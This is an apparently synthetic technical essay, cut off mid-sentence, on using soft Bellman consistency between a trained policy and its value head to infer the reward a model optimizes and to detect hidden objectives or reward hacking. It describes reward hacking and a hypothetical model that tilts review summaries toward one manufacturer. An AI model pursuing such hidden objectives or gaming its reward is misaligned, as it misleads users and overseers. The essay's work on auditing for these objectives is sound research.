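# Soft Bellman consistency as a test of what a policy is optimizing

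## The soft Bellman equation, value heads and the question

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system receives a number, called the reward, for each action, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs and walking robots, and language model developers use it after the initial training on text, for example to train a model to follow instructions or solve mathematical problems.

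Soft Bellman consistency is an equation that holds at the optimum of a common form of this training. It relates the system's action probabilities, its expected future reward, and the reward itself. Many trained systems contain both action probabilities and a learned estimate of future reward. An outside examiner can use these to compute the reward that would make the two consistent, then compare it with the reward the developers say they used. A mismatch might reveal an undisclosed objective.

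### From reward to value

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, which contains everything relevant to what happens next. It takes an action a, receives the reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s', sometimes at random. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action in every state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its full amount, while γ = 1 leaves all rewards undiscounted. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards, and the value of a state is the average return from that state onwards.

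Values obey the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the average reward of the next step plus γ times the average value of the state after it. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over actions, and the policy picks the maximizing action. This makes it hard to infer the reward from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that such a policy typically uses a single action in each state, and that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. The best action gets probability 1 whether it is slightly or vastly better than the next best one.

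### The soft optimum, step by step

Entropy regularization removes this difficulty by adding a bonus for randomness. The entropy of a policy in state s is H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), with natural logarithms. It is zero when one action has probability 1, and log n when n actions are equally likely. Training maximizes the expected discounted sum of r + βH, where β, the training temperature, is the weight on entropy. Some papers write α, λ or τ instead of β.

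Let V(s) be the soft value of a state: the best attainable sum of expected future reward and β times expected future entropy, counted from s. Let Q(s,a) be the corresponding amount once the system has taken action a:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

The expectation runs over the possible next states. Q leaves out the entropy of the choice at s, because by then the choice is over. That entropy enters V:

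V(s) = max over p of { Σ p(a) Q(s,a) + β H(p) }

Here p ranges over all ways of spreading probability over the actions. The expression in braces is strictly concave in p, so it has a single maximum. Setting its derivative with respect to p(a) to zero, with a multiplier η that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, gives

Q(s,a) − β log p(a) − β − η = 0

so p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β). Dividing by the sum over all actions turns these numbers into probabilities. Now put the result back into the braces. For every action, Q(s,a) − β log p(a) comes to the same number, β log Σ exp(Q/β), and the expression in braces is just the average of that number over actions. Hence

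V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

Together with the equation for Q, these are the soft Bellman equations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the same proof for β = 1.

The word "soft" refers to the log-sum-exp in the formula for V, which is a smoothed maximum. With n actions, it lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus β log n. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the largest Q, and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. A larger β flattens the policy, and for any β above zero every action keeps some probability. This matters here because the logarithm of an action's probability measures how far its Q falls short of V.

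Q depends on the V of later states, and V depends on Q. If every run ends after a limited number of steps, we can solve the equations backwards from the end. If runs can go on forever and γ is below 1, we can start from any guess and apply the equations repeatedly. Kang shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the unique solution.

### A small example, and the implied reward

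An example task has two steps, with γ = 1 and β = 1. From the starting state S, action L leads to state A and action R leads to state B, both with reward 0. The two actions at A give rewards of 2 and 0, and the two at B give rewards of 1 and 0. The run then ends in a terminal state with value 0.

Working backwards, we get V(A) = log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127 and V(B) = log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313. Of the 2.127 at A, 1.762 is expected reward and 0.365 is entropy. Since the first moves give no reward, Q(S,L) = V(A) and Q(S,R) = V(B), so V(S) = log(e^2.127 + e^1.313) = 2.494. The policy at S is therefore π(L) = exp(2.127 − 2.494) = 0.693 and π(R) = 0.307.

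So far the calculation has run from the reward to the policy. Taking the logarithm of the policy equation and substituting for Q lets it run the other way:

implied reward = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

For action L at S this is log 0.693 + 2.494 − 2.127 = 0, and for R it is log 0.307 + 2.494 − 1.313 = 0. Both first moves did in fact pay nothing. The formula recovers the final payments as well:

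| State | Action | Reward | Q | π | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | L, to A | 0 | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0 |
| S | R, to B | 0 | 1.313 | 0.307 | 0 |
| A | better | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 2 |
| A | worse | 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0 |
| B | better | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| B | worse | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | 0 |

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. Fix any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v on the states. Then exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with v as its soft value, and it is the implied reward. (The policy without v leaves the reward open.)

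An examiner usually has some belief about the reward, based on the developers' documents or the training code. The soft Bellman residual is the implied reward minus the reward the examiner believes the system received at that step. If the examiner's beliefs are correct, every residual in the example is zero. If the examiner wrongly believed that the better action at A gave a reward of 1, the residual would be 1 for that action and zero for all the others.

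### Where the equation comes from

The equations began as a tool for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer goals by recovering a reward from observed actions. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, used records of people's behaviour, including more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving, to predict what they would do. The principle is to choose the most random policy among those that match the recorded behaviour in chosen respects. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, showed that this policy has a recursive form, with a log-sum-exp where Bellman's procedure has a maximum. The method in effect treats the observed person as maximizing return plus an entropy bonus, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes.

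Economists had reached the same result in a different way. In their models of dynamic discrete choice, a worker or shopper always takes the best option, but each option carries a random bonus that only the person choosing can see. Kang proves that when these bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities and the Q function are the same as in the entropy model, and that no one can distinguish the two models from a record of states and actions. Randomness in a policy therefore does not by itself show that anything rewarded randomness.

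Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, used the equations in the forward direction, to train simulated swimming and walking robots. They stress that the entropy bonus covers future choices as well as the present one, so the optimal policy randomizes its present choice and also favours states that leave many good courses of action open. This bonus is why V(A) and V(B) in the small example both exceed the expected reward from those states.

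In the same year Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, drew out the consequence that matters most for an examiner. The relation between value, policy and reward holds for every action, including the ones that the policy rarely takes, and it adds up along any sequence of actions. With a deterministic environment, for a path from s₁ to s_t,

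V(s₁) − γ^(t−1) V(s_t) = Σ γ^(i−1) [ r(s_i,a_i) − β log π(a_i|s_i) ]

where i runs from 1 to t − 1. They call this path consistency. In the example, the path that goes left and takes the better action has total reward 2 and a summed log-probability of −0.494, so the right-hand side is 2.494. The path that goes right and takes the worse action pays nothing and has a summed log-probability of −2.494, which again gives 2.494. All four paths give V(S). Put differently, the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and the two paths that pay nothing are equally likely, at 0.083 each, although one starts with the favoured move and the other does not.

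Nachum and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step relation for all states and actions, they are the optimal policy and the optimal soft value for that reward. They then turn the relation into a training method, Path Consistency Learning, which adjusts a policy network and a value network to reduce the square of a "soft consistency error". For a one-step path, this error is the soft Bellman residual with the opposite sign. An examiner would measure that same residual after training.

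The measurement is harder when the next state is random. The implied reward contains the average of V over possible next states, but a record of one run shows only one of them. Nachum and colleagues warn that squaring an error computed from single samples gives a biased answer, because it counts the variance of the next state's value as inconsistency. An examiner therefore has to average over repeated draws of the next state before squaring.

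### Language models and the reference model

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the transition is deterministic unless the model calls tools whose output varies. The reward usually comes only at the end, from a learned model of human preferences or a program that verifies the answer, and γ is normally 1.

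Developers seldom want such a model to be as random as possible. They want it to stay close to the model they started from, the reference model π_ref. In place of an entropy bonus, the objective therefore has a penalty: β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) under the policy and is zero when the two agree. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give the reason for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers plausible and stops training from driving the output into degenerate text that happens to score well. The derivation goes through as before, with π_ref as a weight:

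V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

implied reward = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the last equation for text generation with γ = 1. It puts the log-ratio alone on the left, so the shift in a token's probability equals the token's reward plus the change in value it causes. A token with no reward of its own can therefore gain probability, as action L does in the example, because it leads to text that is more likely to get a good final score.

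The entropy version is the special case of a uniform reference model, apart from a constant. If the two-step task replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty for diverging from a 50:50 reference policy, the policy would be the same, but the values would be lower by log 2 for each remaining step, giving V(A) = 1.434, V(B) = 0.620 and V(S) = 1.108. An examiner who mistakenly put these values into the entropy formula would get an implied reward 0.693 too low for every action. That error is easy to spot because it is the same everywhere. With a real reference model, which gives some tokens thousands of times the probability of others, the error would differ from token to token and could be mistaken for a reward.

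The formula must also use the same reference model as the penalty. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the one-step condition for an arbitrary reference distribution μ: at the optimum, β log(π/μ) equals the quantity that training is improving, minus a constant that depends only on the context. In Zhang's method, μ is the earlier checkpoint that generated the current batch of data. It changes during training, so using the starting model as μ would be wrong there.

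All of this describes the optimum of an objective. A network that outputs probabilities is not guaranteed to be at that optimum, and *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) cautions that an arbitrary scorer of text need not be a soft-optimal policy for the reward one has in mind.

### Value heads

Computing the implied reward requires V, which could come from a value head. A neural network turns its input into internal activations, layer by layer, and a small final part, the head, turns those activations into an output. In a language model, the policy head outputs one score (a logit) for each possible next token. A value head, or critic, outputs a single number for the current state, which is a prediction of the future reward.

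Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method of *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains a value head. Brown and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the policy and value heads share a network body. Training alternates between generating answers with the current policy and training both the policy and the value head on them. The value head's loss is the squared difference between its output and an estimate of value built from those answers. The policy's update uses the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the value head had predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable. PPO also clips the update, so that the policy gains nothing from moving the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1.

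The value head is thus a by-product of training, where it supplies a baseline that makes learning less noisy. A developer who can get a baseline with less computation doesn't need it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets one by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each answer's score with those of the group. Every token of an answer then gets the same advantage, and no network has to predict the score of an unfinished answer. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classes PPO and VAPO as methods that keep a learned value function, and GRPO and DAPO as methods that drop it. A learned value function has to be updated as the policy changes, while sampling groups of answers takes a lot of computation when a single attempt is long, as Zhang points out for agents that use tools.

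A model trained with GRPO has no value head for an examiner to compare with its policy. PPO does train a value head, but the developers may not have kept it, and it may estimate plain value (expected reward alone) rather than the soft value that the formula requires.

### Two temperatures

The temperature in the soft Bellman equation is the training temperature β, the weight on entropy, or on closeness to the reference model, in the objective. It shapes the policy during training and is fixed once training ends. The sampling temperature T is a separate setting, chosen when the finished model is used. The software divides the logits by T before converting them to probabilities. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower T concentrates the output on the most likely tokens, and a higher T spreads it out.

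In a one-step problem with an entropy bonus, sampling a soft-optimal policy trained at β with temperature T gives the same policy as training at βT, because the policy depends only on the ratio of Q to temperature. This equivalence fails over several steps. Sampling the example's policy at T = 2 moves π(L) closer to one half but leaves V(A) and V(B) unchanged. Retraining with β = 2 would raise V(A) and V(B), because both include entropy weighted by β, so the policy at S would differ from the one sampled at T = 2.

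The log π in the implied reward should come from the policy that the objective trained, but the probabilities recorded with the model's outputs may differ from that policy's. Zhang observes that the probabilities used to generate training data reflect the sampling temperature and other adjustments, and that the generation software and the training software can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters.

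### Reward hacking, hidden objectives and the question

Reward hacking is scoring high on the reward in use while failing the purpose it stood for. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition based on a proxy reward, which training uses, and a true reward, which captures what the designers want. The pair is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

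The condition is easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues show that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards fails to meet it only when one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect proxy can therefore be hacked, although training may not produce a policy that does so.

A hidden objective is one that a policy's behaviour serves but that nobody has told the examiner about. For example, a model might summarize product reviews accurately on the whole but tilt the summaries towards one manufacturer. The tilt might come from a deliberate addition to the reward or from a flaw in the reward that nobody noticed. In the second case, the hidden objective is also a reward hack. But a reward hack need not involve a hidden objective, because the examiner may know the proxy down to the code and still not know that it fails its purpose.

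The question is whether comparing a trained value head with the policy's action probabilities, at one temperature or several, can reveal a hidden objective or reward hacking. Supporters argue that it can because the policy and soft value together determine the reward at every step, so an examiner who has both can calculate it. Critics reply that some reward makes any policy consistent with any value function, so finding that reward shows little unless one limits which rewards are admissible. Others would drop the value head and infer the objective from the system's behaviour across enough different situations. The most basic doubt is whether trained networks are soft optimizers. If they are not, the implied reward will mix accidents of training with whatever the policy is optimizing.

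## The case for reading the reward off a policy and its value function

The claim that an examiner can calculate a system's reward rests on the theorem of Cao and colleagues that exactly one reward, the implied reward, fits a given full-support policy π and state function v. The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions and a γ below 1, and it assumes that the examiner knows β, γ and how actions lead from state to state. The reward in question is

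r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

### Why there is exactly one reward

Half of the proof is the derivation of that formula, which solves the policy equation for the reward and so leaves only one candidate.

The other half has to show that this reward really has v as its optimal soft value, rather than some different function V*. Cao and colleagues substitute the formula into the soft Bellman equation for V*. With g(s) = (V*(s) − v(s))/β for the scaled error, the result is

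exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s')])

At the state where g is smallest, every term on the right is at least exp(γ min g), so their average is too. Hence min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative. At the state where g is largest, the same comparison gives max g ≤ γ max g, so max g cannot be positive. The error g is therefore zero everywhere, and V* = v.

That last step fails when γ = 1, as in the two-step example and most language model training. If every run ends, we can instead work backwards from the terminal state, which has value 0, so g is zero there. By the equation, g is then zero in every state one step from the end, then two steps from the end, and so on.

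Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides n(k − 1) numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the state values provide the remaining n. In the two-step example, the six rewards correspond to three free probabilities, one each at S, A and B, and three state values.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the policy and the value function together determine the reward completely, while the policy alone gives no direct information about the value function. The value head is therefore useful to an examiner because it supplies the values missing from the policy's behaviour.

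### What the value adds

Suppose the training code for the two-step task adds an undocumented bonus of 1 for moving right. The trained policy at S then becomes π(L) = 0.454 and π(R) = 0.546, and V(S) rises to 2.918. Suppose the training code for a second system instead adds 1 to both rewards at B. The policy at B doesn't change, because both actions gain equally, and moving right is worth as much as in the first system. The two policies are identical in every state, so no one could distinguish the systems from a record of their actions, however long.

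The value of B distinguishes the two systems, since it is 1.313 in the first and 2.313 in the second. In the first system, the implied reward for moving right is log 0.546 + 2.918 − 1.313 = 1, so an examiner who expected 0 would find a residual of 1 at the step that carried the bonus. In the second, the same calculation gives 0 for moving right and an extra 1 for each action at B.

Every path through the task has the same total reward in both systems, but the difference between them matters when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues want the specific reward because it allows predictions in a different environment. They draw on the Lucas critique from economics, which holds that a pattern fitted to past decisions can fail once circumstances change. Suppose a new action at S also leads to B, with no reward of its own, and both developers retrain. In the first system, R is e times (about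 2.7 times) as likely as the new action, because only R carries the bonus. In the second, the new action becomes as likely as R, because every action at B carries extra reward.

A value head also has an advantage over the developers' documents. It learns from the rewards the system received, so it would learn to predict even a bonus that nobody wrote down. The calculation doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what the bonus was for, though it does require the head to estimate soft value accurately, which later sections examine.

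### Searching over Q instead of rewards

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains systems to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, have built algorithms on the same correspondence. Many earlier methods estimate a reward, train a policy on it, compare that policy with the expert's, adjust the estimate and repeat. Training the policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and alternating between updating the reward and the policy can be unstable.

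Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the alternation by learning a single function, Q. They set β = 1 and define an inverse soft Bellman operator, which turns a Q function into a reward:

(T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s')]

V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

They prove that for a fixed policy this operator pairs every reward with exactly one Q function. They also show that, for a fixed Q, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), at which point V^π becomes the familiar log Σ exp Q. One function therefore contains a policy, a value function and a reward, and the search over rewards and policies becomes a search over Q. The quantity to maximize is

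J(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first term is large when the implied reward is high on the actions the expert took. The second subtracts the soft value of the starting states s₀, which is the most that any policy could obtain under the same reward, including entropy. The factor 1 − γ puts this total on the same scale as a one-step average. Together, the terms favour a reward under which the expert does well compared with the best possible policy. The concave function φ keeps the reward from growing without limit. Garg and colleagues use, for example, φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where the constant α sets how strongly the function penalizes large rewards.

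The algorithm starts from an arbitrary Q network. It repeatedly draws recorded steps and adjusts the network's parameters to increase J. In the online version, half of the steps come from the expert and half from the learner's own attempts. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it is impossible to sum over all of them, so the algorithm also trains a separate policy network to follow Q. Once training stops, Q(s,a) − γV(s') gives the reward for any observed step. Garg and colleagues say the method adds about 15 lines of code to a standard soft Q-learning program.

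IQ-Learn tested its recovered rewards on simulated tasks with known rewards. The Pearson correlation between recovered and true rewards, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none, was 0.99 for balancing a pole, 0.92 for landing a spacecraft, 0.99 for a one-legged hopping robot, 0.86 for a running robot and 0.67 for the video game Pong. On the hopping robot, two other imitation methods reached 0.90 and 0.72. In a small grid world, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in less than a third of the time.

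These results show that the inverse operator works with neural networks and limited data. But the 0.99 figure for the hopping robot is weaker evidence for an examiner than it looks, because it comes from comparing total rewards over whole episodes. The two systems with hidden bonuses described above have equal totals on every path, so comparing totals could not have told them apart. Garg and colleagues also note that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics of the environment, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments.

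Demonstrations do not include the expert's value function, so by the theorem they do not determine the reward. IQ-Learn returns a single reward because φ selects one, and the next section gives reasons to doubt that choice.

### The missing level of each state

A policy determines the differences between the Q-values of the actions in a state, since β log π(a|s) − β log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). It doesn't determine their common level, because adding the same number to all the Q-values in a state leaves the policy there unchanged. This number is the state offset. Every method that works from behaviour has to set it somehow, and here φ supplies it.

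In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) write one linear equation per action for each state, relating the action's reward to the rewards of the other actions, the log-probabilities and the values of the next states. They solve these equations backwards from the terminal states, where the future value is zero. If the task has no clear end, they iterate until the solution converges. They describe the result as a closed-form recovery of the true reward.

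Kalweit and colleagues prove that for n actions the system has rank n − 1, so the equations leave one number undetermined, the state offset. In the two-step example, a solver that returns the smallest solution would turn the rewards of 2 and 0 at A into 1 and −1, and the rewards of 1 and 0 at B into 0.5 and −0.5. To reproduce the policy at S, it would then assign 0.16 to L and −0.16 to R, although the true reward for both moves was 0. Kalweit and colleagues also approximate the value of the next state by its largest Q instead of the log-sum-exp, so their equations differ slightly from the soft Bellman equations even when the offsets are right.

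The test used a 32 × 32 grid with 50 coloured objects and 1.7 million steps whose action frequencies matched the true softmax policy. It measured how much true value a policy loses when it optimizes the recovered reward. The loss was 0.09, compared with 11.58 for standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the calculation took under 2 minutes instead of about 8 hours. But this measure depends on how well the policy behaves in the original environment, and a wrong offset need not harm that behaviour if the errors at successive states compensate for one another, as they do in the example.

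*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the offset as a separate problem. Its method recovers the reward in three stages and trains each component in turn, without returning to an earlier one.

The first stage trains a diffusion policy on the demonstrations. A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. To do this, it learns the direction in which a small change to an action would make the action more likely. At a soft optimum with a uniform reference policy, that direction is the slope of Q with respect to the action, divided by β. A second network learns a Q function with matching slopes, and a third learns the corresponding soft value V. The third network minimizes the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q − V)/β and the actions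 come from the reference policy. This loss is smallest when V equals the log-sum-exp of Q, so the network can learn V without summing over infinitely many actions.

Chen and colleagues prove that even perfect matching leaves Q correct only up to an unknown offset b(s), because slopes do not determine level. The second stage estimates this offset. At absorbing states, such as a completed or failed task that the system cannot leave, the true Q is known to be zero, so the method trains b to bring Q to zero there. Everywhere else, it chooses b to keep both the implied rewards and the offsets small. The third stage fits a reward network to Q(s,a) − γV(s') with the corrected functions.

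On six tasks with simulated mazes and robot arms and hands, the recovered rewards for individual actions had an average Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, against 0.53 for IQ-Learn and 0.69 for the best of the other methods. Comparing rewards action by action is a stricter test than comparing episode totals. The average rank correlation, which considers only the order of the rewards, was 0.85, against 0.64 for IQ-Learn. Training took between 0.4 and 1.9 hours per task, roughly half the time of the fastest alternative or less. Removing the offset lowered performance across the tasks, so the level of each state matters in practice.

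In the two-step example, fixing the value of the absorbing states at 0 leaves V(S), V(A) and V(B) undetermined. A preference for small rewards is needed to choose among the remaining possibilities. The table compares the true reward with two others that produce exactly the same policy. One comes from setting all values to zero, so that each reward is log π. The other has the smallest sum of squared rewards over the six actions.

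| State | Action | True reward | All values zero | Smallest rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | L, to A | 0 | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| S | R, to B | 0 | −1.18 | −0.17 |
| A | better | 2 | −0.13 | 1.08 |
| A | worse | 0 | −2.13 | −0.92 |
| B | better | 1 | −0.31 | 0.42 |
| B | worse | 0 | −1.31 | −0.58 |

The smallest rewards have a correlation of 0.86 with the true ones, and the log-probabilities alone reach 0.66. Six actions are too few for a benchmark, but they show how high the correlation can be when a method captures the policy but gets the values wrong. The correlation of 0.77 in the robot tasks could therefore still leave sizeable errors at individual steps. An examiner looking for a small hidden bonus needs accurate rewards at those steps, and measuring the value function would remove the need to guess the offsets.

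### Reading a language model's logits as Q-values

A language model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its logits. A soft-optimal policy trained with an entropy bonus of weight β has probabilities proportional to exp(Q/β). This similarity suggests that the logits, multiplied by β, are Q-values. If so, the model would contain its own value function, and an examiner would not need a value head.

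Rafailov and colleagues prove the part of this idea that concerns rewards. Each text has only one history, so the possible texts form a tree that branches at every token. With a fixed reference model, rewards and optimal Q functions on this tree correspond one-to-one. If two rewards differ, working backwards from the ends of the finished texts leads to a token where they differ but all later rewards agree. The value of the following text is then the same under both, so the Q-values at that token must differ by as much as the rewards do. In the other direction, subtracting the value of the next state from Q gives the reward.

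The result starts from a given Q function, though, and logits are a Q function only if their absolute level in each state is meaningful, not just the differences between them. Suppose one network gives the two actions at A the logits 2 and 0, which are the true Q-values in the example, and another gives them 7 and 5. Both networks choose the better action with probability 0.881. But the log-sum-exp is 2.127 for the first network and 7.127 for the second, so the second network's logits imply rewards of 7 and 5 at A and −5 for the move that leads there.

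Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues met this problem when they used IQ-Learn to fine-tune language models in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They treat a pretrained model's logits as initial Q-values and compute V from their log-sum-exp. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so they warn that only the differences between tokens need to be accurate at the start, and that the state value can be arbitrarily wrong. Ordinary pretraining gives no reason to expect an accurate state value, since its loss depends only on the probabilities.

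Their training objective does depend on the level. For each token of the example texts they minimize

λ (v(s) + log π(a|s) − γ v(s'))² − log π(a|s)

where λ plays the part of β and v is the soft value divided by λ. The last term is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The expression in brackets is the implied reward divided by λ, so the first term again favours small rewards. With λ = 0, only ordinary next-token training remains. Wulfmeier and colleagues set the value of finished texts to zero and mention that one could model the state value separately, but they found this unnecessary for the performance of their models.

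Nobody knows the true reward behind a collection of human-written texts, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with standard quality scores. They had the models write outputs, added up the rewards over each one and calculated rank correlations with the scores. The correlation was 0.64 for summaries of online posts, scored by ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human-written summary. It was 0.43 for English-to-German translation, scored by a similar overlap measure, and 0.17 for school-level mathematics problems, scored by whether the answer was correct. They suspect that the last figure is low because correctness depends only on the final number, while the reward covers the whole solution. These results come from a version of the method that also trains on some of the model's own outputs, which helps it distinguish them from the human examples.

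Models that had only ordinary next-token training did much worse. Rewards extracted from their logits had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with every score, so they were no use for judging output quality. One cause may be that the levels of these logits are arbitrary. Another may be that a text's probability under the model does not track its quality. The experiment does not separate the two.

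### Endogenous rewards

More recent work nevertheless extracts what it calls endogenous rewards from the logits of pretrained models and uses them to train those models further. These rewards come from the model itself rather than from human ratings or a separate reward model. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Generalist Reward Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025) for this approach and develops it for reasoning problems. Chen, Jiang and colleagues are a different group from the one behind the loop-free method.

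They assume that pretraining leaves a model soft Bellman consistent, with logits equal to soft Q-values, and compute its endogenous reward with the implied-reward formula. To justify the assumption, they compare two training objectives. Next-token training maximizes the log-probability of the text, which for each token is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of all logits when β = 1. A method used in inverse reinforcement learning maximizes Q(s,a) minus the log-sum-exp of Q over all actions, for each recorded action a. The two expressions are the same if the logits are treated as Q-values, so the same logits are optimal for both.

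The identity is correct, but neither objective depends on the level of each state, so the identity cannot show that a particular set of logits has the right level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, but argue that softmax normalization fixes the level and makes the recovered reward the "unique minimal-norm reward" that fits the data, a claim disputed in the next section.

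Their method also rewards the model at each step for moving closer to a consensus distribution over next tokens. To build this distribution, the model writes 64 solutions to each problem, a checker keeps the ones with a correct final answer, and the method derives the consensus from those. The method raised the success rate of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a competition mathematics benchmark from 46.2% to 65.2%. Without the consensus reward it reached 58.4%, and an earlier endogenous-reward method reached 53.9%.

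These gains are weak evidence that logits contain the right values. The consensus term includes the state value with the opposite sign, so V(s) − γV(s') cancels when the term is added to the endogenous reward. This leaves only the log-probability of the token and the change in distance from the consensus. Shifting all the logits in any state by the same amount would not change this final reward, so the experiments would have had the same results with any state values.

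A separately trained value head avoids the difficulty because its loss depends on the level of its predictions. If the head gave A a value of 7.127 when the correct value was 2.127, its squared error would be 25, and training would push the prediction down. The implied reward also uses log π rather than the raw logits, so even for the network with logits of 7 and 5, a head that gives A its correct value yields the task's true rewards. These are log 0.881 + 2.127 = 2 for the better action and log 0.119 + 2.127 = 0 for the worse one.

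## The objection that agreement alone proves nothing, and tests that restrict the reward

The main objection to relying on the implied reward comes from the same theorem that makes it unique. The theorem holds for any function on the states, even one unrelated to the system, so some reward always makes a policy and a value function consistent. Finding such a reward is therefore not evidence of anything.

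Suppose an examiner has the right policy for the two-step task but a broken value head, which returns 5 for S, −3 for A and 10 for B. The implied rewards are then 7.63 for moving left and −6.18 for moving right at S, −3.13 and −5.13 for the two actions at A, and 9.69 and 8.69 for the two at B. No developer would choose these rewards, but a system trained on them would end up with exactly this policy and these soft values.

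The soft Bellman residual is a better test because it compares the implied reward with a specific reward and can be nonzero. But the implied reward includes any error in the value head, so a nonzero residual may come from a hidden reward or from a bad value estimate. To tell these apart, an examiner has to know something about the reward in advance or observe the system under more than one condition.

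### The log-probability as a reward

The simplest case of agreement that proves nothing sets every value to zero. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the reward r = log π is consistent with any policy π when β = 1 (for other temperatures, the reward is β log π). With V = 0, the Q-values are the log-probabilities. Their exponentials are the probabilities, which add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so V is again zero.

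The system then gets the highest reward for the action it already takes most often. In each state, its expected reward is minus the entropy of its choice of action, so the entropy bonus cancels it exactly.

On this reading, the system does not plan. In the two-step task, it favours moving left only because that move has the higher immediate reward, and the rewards available at A do not affect its choice. Cao and colleagues point out that a common form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning tacitly makes the same assumption, because it treats the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. No behaviour in this environment could contradict that assumption.

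Van der Laan and colleagues show that replacing the true reward with the log-probability shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the differences between policies are still correct. In the example, going left and taking the better action earns 1 more under the true reward than going right and taking the better action. The summed log-probabilities of the two paths are −0.494 and −1.494, which also differ by 1. Behaviour therefore shows how much more one course of action is worth than another, as long as the discount factor and the environment stay the same, but not at which step the reward arrives.

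### Potential shaping

The reward can still vary, but only by adding a term of the form γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where Φ, called a potential, is any function on the states. If runs end, Φ must be zero in the terminal state. The new reward can look very different, but the optimal policy is the same.

Kang proves this by writing down the new solution and verifying it. With the sign convention used here, the new Q-values are Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Subtracting one number from all the Q-values in a state lowers their log-sum-exp by that number, so the new soft value is V(s) − Φ(s). The soft Bellman equation for the new reward then reads

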